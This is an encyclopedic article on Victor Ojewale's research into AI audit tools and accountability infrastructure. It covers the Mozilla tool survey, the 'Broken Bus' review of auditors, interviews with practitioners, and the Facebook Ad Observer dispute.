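# Victor Ojewale on AI audit tools and accountability infrastructure

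## Victor Ojewale and the study of AI audits up to early 2024

Victor Ojewale is a PhD student in computer science at Brown University who studies how people audit AI systems and what gives an audit consequences. The main paper he has led combines a survey of several hundred audit tools with interviews of 35 practitioners. It was released as a preprint in February 2024 and published in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors have plenty of tools for setting standards and evaluating AI systems, but few for discovering harms, communicating results and pressing for change. They define tools broadly to include software, services, frameworks and documents, even checklists and statements of principle. They want the field to move beyond evaluation tools and build lasting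 infrastructure that helps auditors turn findings into consequences.

Ojewale studied computer science at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria from 2015 to 2020. According to his CV, he worked as a data scientist at SeqHub Analytics from November 2020 to September 2023, where he led the technical team in Nigeria. The CV also lists a research assistantship in Brown University's RISE Lab from November 2020. He began working on audit tools in July 2022, as a research assistant on the Mozilla Foundation's Open Source Audit Tooling project. He started his doctorate at Brown more than a year later, in autumn 2023. His advisor there is Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who directs the university's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR), according to the center's profile page *Victor Ojewale*.

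Five people in the Mozilla project wrote two papers together. Ojewale is first author of the tool survey. Abeba Birhane led the other paper, a review of who audits AI and to what effect, with Ryan Steed second and Ojewale third. Briana Vecchione and Inioluwa Deborah Raji complete both author lists. The author order on the tool survey seems to have changed late. In January 2024 the review's bibliography listed the survey as forthcoming at CHI 2024 with Raji as first author, but the preprint a month later listed Ojewale first. Ojewale's website dates its acceptance by CHI to January 2025. The review won a prize in 2024. Brown's computer science department reported that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian won the best paper award in 2026 at RLEval, a workshop on evaluating AI agents, for a paper on agents that should hold back from a task.

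### What makes an evaluation an audit

Audits are routine in finance, healthcare and food safety but fairly new in AI. Ojewale and colleagues trace the term "algorithm auditing" to Sandvig and co-authors, who proposed it for methods of detecting discrimination on online platforms. The term has since come to cover almost any independent assessment of an automated system. A New York City law on hiring software and the European Union's Digital Services Act both require audits of some kind.

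The tool survey defines an AI audit as an independent evaluation of the performance, fairness or safety of a deployed AI system. The review *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) is more specific. It requires assessors to work separately from the engineers who built the system and to measure a specific target against stated expectations, which may be a legal threshold or something as loose as a set of principles. The result must also serve accountability, at least implicitly. These conditions exclude mathematical papers on fairness in the abstract and experiments on hypothetical models that the researchers trained themselves. An audit can still examine a stand-in for a commercial product. For example, one audit of Proctorio, an exam-monitoring product, examined OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it.

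Accountability is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. Ojewale and colleagues use the word in what they call the legal-political sense, meaning that someone faces "consequential judgement" for a system's behaviour and impacts. They cite a framework from the study of government, Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI audit, the actor might be a company that sells face recognition, and the forum a regulator or a court. On this account, even an accurate measurement of the system's error rate does not produce accountability if nobody who can judge the company learns of it, or if the judgement has no consequences for the company.

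Auditors' access to a system depends largely on whether they are internal or external to the company. Internal auditors usually have full access, often before release, when they can still influence the system's design. Raji, who led the Mozilla project, describes their aims as checking compliance with the law and the company's own principles, and limiting liability. External auditors are journalists, academics, lawyers, regulators and civil society groups. They choose their own targets and can publish what they find, but most see little of a system's inner workings and have to test it from outside.

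Independence is a matter of degree. Ojewale and colleagues treat internal auditors as independent because they are separate from the product and engineering teams, although they work within the organisation they audit. Birhane and colleagues classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the audited company, so a consulting firm it hires also counts as internal. Oddly, this test makes the "independent auditors" in Article 37 of the Digital Services Act internal, while the outsiders are the "vetted researchers" in Article 40.

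The worry about audits on a company's own terms is known as audit washing. In the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu argue that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance that a system complies with norms and laws, and the company takes credit without doing the work. One of their examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance for a period in which Google had lost several court rulings over its services.

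Their longer case, which is less clear-cut, is the civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018. The two outsiders who led it delivered an 89-page final report in July 2020 that harshly criticized the company's decisions on hate speech and voter suppression. Goodman and Trehu grant that the auditors showed the necessary independence. But nothing obliged Facebook to act, and its chief operating officer answered that the company would not make every change the auditors called for. The audit dealt with company policy more than with algorithms, so it is only an analogy for AI audits, but it shows that auditors can reach an honest finding without the company being obliged to respond to it.

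### An audit that changed products

The standard example of a successful external audit is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial facial analysis systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two existing test sets and found that 80 to 86 percent of the people in them had lighter skin, so they built a new set balanced by gender and skin type. On the new set, the systems misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

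In a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on systems from the three companies named in the first audit, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii. All three had released new versions within seven months of that audit and had narrowed the gaps between groups. Errors on darker-skinned women fell the most, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos, which misclassified 31.4 percent and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively.

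That contrast is evidence that public naming led the companies to improve, but not proof. The comparison covers only five companies, and the original audit had no figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can say whether those two had been improving more slowly or had started from a worse position. Buolamwini was also an author of both studies. Still, all three companies in the original audit quickly fixed the particular fault it had exposed, which would be unlikely if routine maintenance were the whole explanation.

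### The Mozilla project

Raji had done this kind of work before starting the Mozilla project. A fellowship at the Algorithmic Justice League, which began in autumn 2020, gave Raji time to study how people design audits and what gets in their way. In February 2022, Raji launched the Open Source Audit Tooling project as a Mozilla fellow. The announcement described audits as "surprisingly ad hoc", with auditors working in isolation and either writing their own software or making do with mainstream resources that did little for accountability.

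According to Mozilla's project page, the team wanted to learn what tools and resources auditors need to accomplish their goals and how to encourage people to build them. In the first of three planned phases, the team would survey existing tools, in AI and in other industries, and sort them into a taxonomy. It would then look for ways to fill the gaps, including a possible public challenge for developers and a hub for open-source tools and datasets. In the last phase, it would carry out whichever of these looked best.

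The focus on open source had practical and social reasons. Raji thought auditors' tools were fragmented, partly because companies controlled so much of their development, and tools that anyone can obtain and adapt would ease that. Common tools had also helped open-source software communities settle on norms and a shared vocabulary. Auditing lacked both, and a journalist and a compliance officer might use "audit" to mean quite different activities.

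Mozilla planned the initiative for a year. According to Raji's CV, it ran from 2022 to 2025, with three research collaborators and two research assistants. The first phase became the tool survey that Ojewale led. Mozilla's *Auditing AI*, which announced a 2023 funding round, partly shows what the later phases involved. The round gave eight open-source audit projects up to $50,000 each, and members of the team advised on the selection. The team also sent three comments to policymakers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration cited one in a report on AI accountability, and the European Commission cited another in its work on researchers' access to platform data.

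### The "Broken Bus" review

In January 2024, Birhane and colleagues set out to check how often audits achieve accountability. They collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022; an earlier systematic review, by Jack Bandy, had covered 62. They found roughly two thirds of the studies by going through the proceedings of smaller conferences on computing and society by hand, and the rest by searching two large digital libraries for titles containing words such as "audit", "bias" and "fairness". The search did not cover general science journals, economics or sociology.

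They sorted these studies by what the researchers had examined. Most audits looked at a product, a model or an algorithm. Others looked at datasets, and a small group, which the authors call ecosystem audits, examined the people and institutions around a system. Brown and colleagues, for instance, held workshops with families and front-line staff affected by child welfare algorithms. Another category was commentary on auditing itself. The authors then counted words in the abstracts. "Accountability" appeared in 14 percent of those for product, model and algorithm audits and 9 percent of those for data audits, while "bias" appeared in 32.5 and 39.1 percent. "Accountability" also appeared in a third of the ecosystem abstracts, but that was only five of 15. Word counts are a crude measure of what researchers intend, but these fit the authors' reading that academics mostly diagnose faults and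 seldom demand a remedy.

For auditors outside universities, the review relied on selected organisations and their published material. This is how it classed audits by who carries them out:

| Who audits | What Birhane and colleagues examined | Effects they found |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 341 studies | Often unclear; media coverage, occasional reforms |
| Journalism | ProPublica, The Markup | Regulatory action, civil suits, reforms to systems |
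| Civil society | Six groups, among them the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and The Citizen Lab | Lawsuits won, moratoriums, abolition of systems |
| Government | The UK data protection regulator and the US standards institute | Fines, standards |
| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO, Luminos.Law | Systems withdrawn and contracts disclosed, through Foxglove |
| Consulting agencies | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | Some influence on policy through ORCAA; otherwise unclear or unstated |
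| Corporate audit reports | Reports that companies published on their own products | Changes to practice, promises of more |

Journalists had the best results. The authors connect the work of ProPublica and The Markup with a settlement in which the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing advertisements. They also connect it with the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich, urban patients. Civil society groups often got results through the courts. In Idaho, the ACLU won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to support for people with developmental disabilities.

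The audit of HireVue's hiring assessments by ORCAA, a consulting agency, is at the other end. HireVue commissioned the audit and set its scope. It later announced that it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting ORCAA's findings.

In explaining why some audits are effective, Birhane and colleagues give more weight to an audit's framing (its target, the harms in question and its goals) than to the details of its execution. Specific audits did better, because a named company finds it harder to ignore a specific demand. Auditors' relations with the people a system harms also mattered. Birhane and colleagues doubt that timing, or whether auditors are internal or external, is decisive, since insiders with early access may still fail to persuade their own managers. Ojewale puts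 more emphasis on method. He told Brown CS that the journalists succeeded largely because "they have a comprehensive methodology for performing audits".

The ranking needs some caution. The academic sample is broad and includes hundreds of papers that few people noticed, whereas the two news outlets, one of them ProPublica, were included because they are among the most prominent at this work. The evidence of impact also comes from audit reports and news stories, which favours organisations that publicise their victories, and the review acknowledges that the effects of academic work tend to show only years later. *Gender Shades* was itself an academic audit. The review makes a good case that some audits have forced changes and that many have no visible effect, but it gives no success rate for any group and cannot show that a typical journalist's audit achieves more than a typical scholar's.

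The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award, one of two given that year, at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning in Toronto in April 2024. It argues that audits cannot address some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance or the concentration of corporate power, and that these call for moral or rights-based arguments.

The authors saw a gap in how academics conducted audits in cases where audits can help. Their outline of the audit process, taken from the tool survey then in preparation, runs from discovering a harm and choosing a standard, through measuring performance, to communicating the result and advocating for change. Most of the academic studies concentrated on measurement and rarely dealt with discovering the harm or getting anyone to act on the result.

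## What the survey of audit tools counted and found, 2022 to 2025

In the tool survey, Ojewale and colleagues examined whether the tools available to auditors focus on measurement as heavily as the academic audit studies do. Earlier research had covered only small sets of tools. For instance, Lee and Singh compared six open-source fairness toolkits, and Wong and co-authors studied the documentation of 27 AI ethics toolkits. Ojewale and colleagues tried to map everything someone might use to audit an AI system and identify which parts of an audit the tools supported.

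### How the team built the list

In August 2022 the team began looking for audit tools in academic audit studies, news articles, government reports, papers from civil society groups, and law firms' reports and case files. They also drew on existing lists of tools and on their interviews with auditors. In total they found 148 tools, which they grouped into 21 categories by actual or intended use.

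They then used theoretical sampling, a qualitative research technique in which researchers use early results to choose where to look next. For categories with few examples, they searched Google in English and GitHub, a site where developers share code. They searched for the category's name alone or with a phrase such as "audit tool" or "responsible AI", and ended the search when they stopped finding new kinds of tool. They also followed links from the tools they already had. This work added 181 tools by October 2022, and updates through September 2023 added another 61, bringing the preprint's total to 390. The version that CHI published in 2025 has 435. The breakdowns below come from the preprint.

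Some of the newly found tools did not fit the original categories, so the team revised the scheme twice more. The final version had 30 categories and 27 subcategories, sorted into seven stages of an audit. One author labelled each tool by licence, builder, format, intended users and the kind of system it was for, and at least one other author reviewed the labels. The team also gathered data on GitHub activity for the 98 tools with a repository there, and business data for 187 of the 312 organisations behind the tools.

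The team stopped searching when it found no new kinds of tool, rather than trying to find every fairness toolkit or checklist. The survey is therefore a good guide to what kinds of tool exist but a weaker guide to how many there are. The targeted searches favoured categories with few tools, which should have made the final list more even than the field itself. The starting sources may have had the opposite effect, because one of them was a collection of ethical AI frameworks, guidelines and toolkits, where statements of principle are easy to find.

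### From harms discovery to consequences

An audit begins with harms discovery, when auditors decide which systems to examine and what harms to look for. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm reports, is a tool for this stage. Auditors then need standards to judge the system against. The survey calls this stage standards identification and management, and its tools include Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist, which the company designed with practitioners.

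The next two stages supply the evidence. Transparency infrastructure is mostly access that a system's operator controls. Google's AI Test Kitchen, for example, let outsiders try some of the company's models. Data collection tools let auditors gather evidence without relying on such access. The Markup built Citizen Browser, for instance, to collect data that people donate from their own use of online platforms. In performance analysis, auditors measure how accurate or fair the system is, or try to explain its outputs. A typical tool is IBM's AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit for detecting and reducing bias.

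Two stages follow the measurement. Audit communication means presenting the results to a wider audience, using tools such as Google's Facets, which displays datasets visually. Advocacy means organising a response, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, for example, lets advocates fighting algorithm-based cuts to public benefits share resources.

Ojewale and colleagues' diagram of the process shows these stages leading to judgement and then to consequences, with a loop back to harms discovery. This matches Bovens's account of accountability. The survey has no category of tools for judgement or consequences, which depend on regulators, courts, customers or the company's own managers.

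The team derived the stages by sorting tools. It did not ask the auditors it interviewed whether their work followed this sequence, and fitted their answers to the stages afterwards. The sequence is therefore a way of organising the material, and actual audits may skip or reorder steps.

### The counts

The preprint gives two sets of counts, one in its summary table and one in the running text:

| Stage | Group | Summary table | Running text |
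|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Accountability | 45 | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Evaluation | 194 | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Evaluation | 13 | 12 |
| Data collection | Evaluation | 43 | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Evaluation | 126 | 116 |
| Audit communication | Accountability | 2 | 2 |
| Advocacy | Accountability | 14 | 13 |
| Sum of the stages | | 437 | 412 |

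Both columns add up to more than 390, probably because some tools belong to more than one stage. Similarly, the text lists 63 performance analysis tools for accuracy and safety, 33 for explainability and 27 for fairness, which adds up to 123 in a stage of 116. The preprint does not explain why the two columns differ. The authors may have made the table later, from a database that was still growing. The differences are small and barely affect the comparison between groups, but they are a reason not to rely on any single figure.

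Nearly half of the 390 tools belong to the standards stage. They include 75 statements of principle and similar documents, which set out an organisation's broad goals for AI, and 41 checklists and other self-assessments. Only 8 percent of the tools in this stage include any code or data. The rest, about 170 tools, are documents such as white papers and guidebooks. In every other stage, most tools include code or data.

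### Who builds the tools and who can use them

Companies, non-profits, governments and universities all build audit tools, but they tend to build different kinds. Non-profits are especially active in harms discovery and data collection. About 77 percent of the statements of principle came from outside the for-profit sector, many of them from non-profits and governments. Companies with more than 10,000 employees built a disproportionate share of the most popular performance analysis tools.

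The clearest split is between the two ways of getting evidence, transparency infrastructure and data collection tools. For-profit organisations built 75 percent of the transparency infrastructure but only 19 percent of the data collection tools. Only 25 percent of the transparency tools are open source, against 73.8 percent of the data collection tools. One would expect this if companies keep control of the access they offer and outsiders share their methods of getting around that control. However, there are only 12 transparency tools in the text's count, so 25 percent is three tools.

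Overall, 77.9 percent of the tools are free and open source. Ojewale and colleagues attribute this partly to including only publicly listed tools, which leaves out private testing software that companies haven't advertised. The many freely available documents in the standards stage also raise the share. Performance analysis tools are less open. Of these, 30.1 percent are proprietary, as are 42.4 percent of explainability tools. An outsider may be unable to check how a proprietary tool reaches its result.

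### Six to one

The paper's central comparison is between tools for evaluation and tools for accountability. In the preprint's diagram, Ojewale and colleagues count 376 tools for the four evaluation stages (standards, transparency infrastructure, data collection and performance analysis) and 61 for the three accountability stages (harms discovery, audit communication and advocacy). The ratio is about six to one in both the diagram and the text, though the text gives lower counts.

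An obvious objection is that a statement of principle does not evaluate anything. The ratio also depends on where one puts transparency infrastructure, which the preprint groups with evaluation in its diagram but elsewhere lists among the stages "crucial to accountability". These are the ratios under other groupings, calculated from the preprint's counts:

| Grouping | Evaluation | Accountability | Ratio |
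|---|---|---|---|
| As in the preprint | 376 | 61 | 6.2 |
| Without the 75 statements of principle | 301 | 61 | 4.9 |
| Without the statements or the 41 self-assessments | 260 | 61 | 4.3 |
| Without the whole standards stage | 182 | 61 | 3.0 |
| With transparency infrastructure moved to accountability | 363 | 74 | 4.9 |

These figures are rough because they combine counts from the table and the text and ignore tools that belong to two stages. But evaluation tools are still much more common under each of these groupings. Even if all 45 tools added in the published version belonged to the accountability stages, evaluation tools would be more than three times as common.

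Dividing the tools into evaluation and accountability hides where the shortage is. Harms discovery, which is slightly larger than data collection, accounts for 45 of the 61 accountability tools, and only 16 tools serve the stages after measurement. Standards and performance analysis together make up 85 percent of the evaluation tools. Transparency infrastructure is about as small as advocacy, even though it is on the supposedly well-supplied evaluation side. Auditors have a great many documents about what AI systems should be like and many tools for measuring them, a moderate number for finding harms and collecting data, and very few for getting access from companies or acting on the results.

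Even stages with many tools had few or none for some tasks. The survey found six methods for setting standards with affected people, two tools for qualitative analysis, and none designed for cleaning and managing the data in an AI audit.

### Whether a small count means a gap

A count of tools is indirect evidence of what auditors lack, because it treats a widely used program and a PDF that nobody uses equally, and some tasks need fewer tools than others. One good public database of incidents might be enough for everyone, and a seventy-sixth statement of principle would add very little. Some tasks hardly depend on special tools. The ACLU's court victory in Idaho, for example, required lawyers and plaintiffs. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that many barriers to an audit's impact, particularly lack of funding, have nothing to do with tools.

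General-purpose tools make the counts harder to interpret. The list includes Selenium, which automates web browsers, because auditors use it to simulate users and collect data. It also includes Westlaw, a commercial legal database, because advocates can search it for precedents. Neither was made for auditing AI. But the list has only two tools for audit communication, and it leaves out the newspapers, ordinary charting software and websites that auditors also use to communicate their results. If it included general tools consistently, it would have many more for that stage. It would also have more for data cleaning, which auditors can do with any database program or spreadsheet. A count of two or zero at these stages means that few people have built tools specifically for AI audits, not that auditors have nothing to use.

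The search terms may also have missed relevant tools. The list includes Para, an app that helps delivery and ride-hailing drivers avoid bad offers from an algorithm, as a tool for resistance. The makers of such an app have little reason to call it "responsible AI" or an "audit tool". The team also searched for category names alone, which would have helped, but advocacy tools are probably harder to find this way than fairness toolkits that advertise themselves as such.

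The team's expectations may have influenced the result. When the Mozilla Foundation announced the project, it said the first phase would describe the need for audit tools and the gaps in their development, so the team expected gaps before it had counted anything. That doesn't make the result wrong, and the team published its data and code so that others could sort the tools differently.

Ojewale and colleagues relied on English-language search engines and on sources they knew from their own work, and their list consists mainly of English-language tools from Western organisations. Early tests with regional keywords and with translated queries on search engines such as Baidu produced no new tools. They concluded that tools from other languages and regions probably exist but that their method could not find them. They write that their analysis "may not be representative of the global AI auditing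 landscape". They also say that they struggled to avoid treating technology as the answer while studying toolkits that often neglect the non-technical side of an audit.

The counts are also limited by their age, since they mostly describe the field before generative AI became a common target for audits. The team had found 329 of the preprint's 390 tools by October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Later updates added some newer software, including OpenAI's Evals for testing language models.

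The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes code repositories only if they are in the top tenth for popularity on GitHub under a given AI principle. That filter would exclude most of the tools Ojewale and colleagues found, since only a quarter had a GitHub repository. It would be especially likely to exclude advocacy groups and community spaces, which may have no code to share. The survey's broader search suits this question better, even though it also brought in the statements of principle.

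The lack of a registry of audit reports is more convincing evidence of a gap than the overall count of audit communication tools. Ojewale and colleagues found no such registry, nor any other platform for hosting audit results and connecting auditors with journalists and activists. General tools are a poor substitute. Anyone can put a report on a website, but regulators and reporters need a place to look up whether a product has already been audited. The Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory of projects, lists one partial effort, an ACLU tracker for the bias audits that New York City requires of hiring software. The tracker covers only audits under that city's law.

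A large count can also mislead, because it does not show that the tools work. The most popular performance analysis tool that the survey found on GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. Kumar and co-authors argue that SHAP's values are easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for deciding whether a procedure was fair or how someone could contest a decision. The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis* (2023), a report on the tools that governments and international bodies recommend for governing AI, warns that such tools can create false confidence unless someone evaluates them too. The number of evaluation tools is therefore weak evidence that auditors can evaluate systems well, and the auditors Ojewale's team interviewed also had doubts about the methods.

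### Evidence from later work

Interview research also gives the paper's conclusion some support. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) reports interviews with 34 people in seven countries about private-sector audits. These audits followed the stages of a financial audit, but they tended to lack external reporting, robust stakeholder involvement and any measurement of success. The first two match areas where the survey found few tools. The cause may be different, however, because a company that has paid for an audit may prefer not to publish it, and a better publishing tool would not change that.

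*Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop abstract, repeats the argument on the basis of 35 interviews and "over 400 tools". It draws on the same evidence, so it is not a second survey confirming the result. It adds the criticism that evaluation tools, though plentiful, often work in a single language and ignore the context in which people use a system, and it gives a study of multilingual evaluation as an example. If that is right, some of the tools in the largest groups would be of little help in auditing a system whose users speak another language.

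Researchers have since worked on participation, another area where the survey found little. Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026), in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*, studied how to support audits by people without AI expertise, including those a system makes decisions about. Zhao, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, designed audit tools with educators in Hawai`i, where public schools must integrate Hawaiian language and culture into their teaching and where AI systems often perform poorly. CHI 2026 accepted both papers, a year after CHI published the survey.

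## What audit practitioners said they needed

Counting tools could not show which ones auditors used or what obstacles they faced, so Ojewale and colleagues also interviewed 35 people at 24 organisations, including technology companies, government agencies, universities, non-profits and newsrooms. The 27 interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes and were semi-structured, meaning they followed a list of questions but left room to pursue the answers. Twenty-two were with people in North America and five with people in Europe. The team coded the transcripts inductively, labelling passages first and then looking for themes in the labels.

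The team recruited through its own contacts and their referrals, starting with people who had done notable audits. This is a reasonable way to learn what problems auditors run into, but it can't show how common each problem is. Eight or nine government participants (the paper's numbering is inconsistent), about a quarter of the sample, shared a single interview. One journalist, P7 in the paper, supplied many of the quotations on data and the law. The interviewers asked directly about obstacles and unmet needs, which invites complaints, though they asked about successes too.

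### Data that the company has not shaped

Auditors complained about access to data more than almost anything else. Companies decide what outsiders may see, and one civil society auditor thought they mostly let in people who would say nice things about the technology. "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data," the auditor said. Another said Reddit and Twitter had begun charging heavily for their APIs, which let other software request data, because AI developers were scraping the sites to train models. Even when a company offered access, it often required auditors to explain their purpose in advance, which could compromise the test. Companies also left out details such as how they had sampled the data or which model version had produced it.

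External auditors often collected the data themselves with scrapers, programs that copy information from web pages. P7 almost always had to build custom scrapers and put a lot of effort into maintaining them because they "break all the time". The data then needed cleaning. A government auditor said 90 percent of the work was finding out what the tables and columns meant, whether it made sense to join them, and what one could usefully measure. The survey of tools found none designed for this work.

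In *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (Schiff et al., 2024), private-sector auditors also listed missing technical and data infrastructure among their difficulties. Many of these auditors work with the audited company's cooperation, so permission to look at the data evidently does not solve the whole problem.

### The Ad Observer case

Ad Observer is the paper's main example of what can happen to outsiders who collect data without a company's permission. It grew out of a browser extension that the news organisation ProPublica launched in September 2017, when Facebook users could see only the political ads that appeared in their own feeds. Volunteers installed the extension, which copied those ads to a public database. In 2019, Facebook stopped the extension from collecting ad-targeting information, according to The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021)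 by Julia Angwin, who had helped create the extension. Researchers at New York University (NYU) took over the project and launched Ad Observer in 2020.

By then Facebook had a public library of political ads, but it did not show how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Ad Observer's 16,000 volunteers supplied that information, and their data also let the researchers audit the library. Laura Edelson, who led the project, told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy* (2021) that the library was missing more than 100,000 ads. Facebook had also excluded whole categories, such as ads bought by organisations it considered news publishers.

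Facebook objected to the project in the summer of 2020. In October it sent a formal letter giving the researchers 45 days to stop, and Edelson testified that it also demanded they delete the data volunteers had donated. Months of negotiation failed, and on 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. It did not disable the extension, but the researchers needed their personal accounts to use the ad library's API and CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts. Edelson told The Markup that losing the accounts forced the project to shut down both Ad Observatory, its public website on political advertising, and a private tool that civil society groups used to monitor misinformation.

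Mike Clark, a product management director at Facebook, argued the company's case in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021). He wrote that the extension evaded Facebook's detection systems, broke its terms of service and collected data about people who had not installed it. Facebook had offered the researchers a more comprehensive dataset on ad targeting in the 2020 election, which they declined. The company had reason to be careful with outsiders. The Financial Times' *Investigating Facebook* (2021) recounted that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of some 87 million users through a third party, and that in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over privacy violations.

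Edelson replied that Facebook was defending the privacy of advertisers, whose pages are public. Mozilla backed the researchers in *Why Facebook’s claims about the Ad Observer are wrong*. It had reviewed the code before recommending the extension, and found that the extension did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Mozilla was not neutral, since it had urged people to install the extension, but anyone could check the code.

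Clark had also linked the shutdown to Facebook's privacy obligations under its FTC settlement. Two days later Samuel Levine, acting director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had by then backed away from Clark's explanation. According to the news site Rappler, Facebook's spokesman said that the settlement was not itself the reason for the shutdown but required a privacy programme whose rules the researchers had broken.

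The FTC's letter established that Facebook had a choice, but not whether it chose well. Tech Policy Press' *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research* granted that Ad Observer increased the company's risk under the settlement, but noted that every other outside use of Facebook data did too. *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook’s FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics*, in the technology newsletter Stratechery, concluded that Facebook was right on the core issue but had handled it almost completely wrong. But the privacy explanation fits badly with what Facebook did. If the extension was the danger, closing accounts that the researchers used for other data did nothing to remove that danger.

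Ad Observatory later returned, and the NYU team offers it on its Cybersecurity for Democracy *Resources* page for searching political ads across Meta's platforms. The Firefox version of the extension was last updated in November 2022, according to Mozilla's add-on listing.

### Legal risk

Several interviewees feared legal action as well as the loss of their accounts. Their main concern was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. It has no clear exemption for public-interest research. Ojewale and colleagues note that Facebook used the word "unauthorized" several times when explaining the Ad Observer shutdown. P7 called it insane "how much lawyering I need to even get one tool off the ground". Another auditor said that organisations sometimes hired outside contractors for audits partly to pass on the legal risk.

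The paper warns that an auditor who breaks a platform's terms of service could face criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. US courts had already reduced that risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Act on behalf of researchers who wanted to test websites with fake accounts. The lead plaintiff was Christian Sandvig, whose work gave algorithm auditing its name. A federal district court ruled in March 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms was not in itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court then read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a police officer who had misused a database he was allowed to search. Neither ruling stops a company from suing for breach of contract, and a small newsroom may give up a project over legal fees alone.

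An exemption from the Act would not have stopped Facebook from closing the NYU researchers' accounts either, because Facebook did not need a court to do that. Edelson asked Congress for a safe harbour law to clarify the legal position of researchers who collect platform data. Separately, she asked it to require platforms to publish their ads and widely seen public posts.

### Inside access or outside testing

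Interviewees disagreed about what kind of access to ask for. One civil society auditor wanted data directly from the platforms and the chance to run controlled experiments with it. An auditor at a startup imagined an independent public archive that many organisations could build on. One interviewee, P7, distrusted access on a company's terms, warning that "inside access can actually be a trap" because the view from inside is so limited. P7 thought a journalist could learn more from a system's outputs, which are what affect people. P7 preferred an exemption from the anti-hacking law to the access promised by the EU's Digital Services Act because, in P7's experience, platforms that had to provide APIs had always made real accountability impossible.

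But P7 also proposed an "inspectability API", a compulsory standard interface that would let researchers test a platform with different user profiles and locations. The two views are compatible, because such an interface would make testing from outside easier and auditors would not have to rely on the company's account of its own algorithm. However, the company would still run the interface and could treat test profiles differently from real users.

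Ad Observer illustrates the value of having both kinds of access. Its volunteers saw only a small fraction of the ads on Facebook, so the researchers took most of their data from the company's library. But without the volunteers, they would have had no independent way to find out what the library was missing.

Since 29 October 2025, the Digital Services Act has let researchers in the EU apply to a national regulator for non-public data from the largest online platforms and search engines. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they need the data to study systemic risks in the EU. A separate provision gives a wider group of researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

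Researchers apply to a regulator, so the company no longer picks its own auditors, which addresses part of P7's objection. Researchers still have to explain their project before they see any non-public data, and most newsrooms would not qualify as research organisations. The scheme covers only services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it does not apply to a hospital's triage software or a welfare agency's fraud model.

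### Vague standards and doubtful methods

The survey of tools had found more documents for setting standards than anything else, yet auditors still lacked standards they could use. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, surveyed 152 audit practitioners and found that 62 percent used existing tools such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, but only 7 percent used a standard framework for the whole audit.

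Most of the documents apply to many kinds of system, which makes them too general for an auditor to work out what to measure from them. A civil society auditor was nervous that lawmakers were writing audits into policy without settling the question "What are we auditing for?" Other participants found that checklists and templates concentrated on fairness. One wanted guidance on "the non-fairness components of an audit", and a government participant described piecing together separate open-source tools to cover explainability, privacy and transparency.

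Auditors wanted standards to be both uniform and specific to each setting. This is difficult because a test that suits hiring software may be useless for a medical model. A participant at a large technology company suggested dividing regulatory guidance into "must, could, should". The law would set a minimum for every company, more precise guidance would describe feasible ways to comply, and best practices would give ambitious companies something to aim for. This could meet both needs if regulators can write the precise guidance for each field.

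Some auditors also doubted the methods in popular evaluation tools. One at a startup said, "I'm still not convinced of the validity, even ..." Ojewale and colleagues use SHAP as an example of the problem, though none of the auditors they quote mentions it. SHAP scores how much each input contributes to a prediction. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. Those changes depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders or approximates that average.

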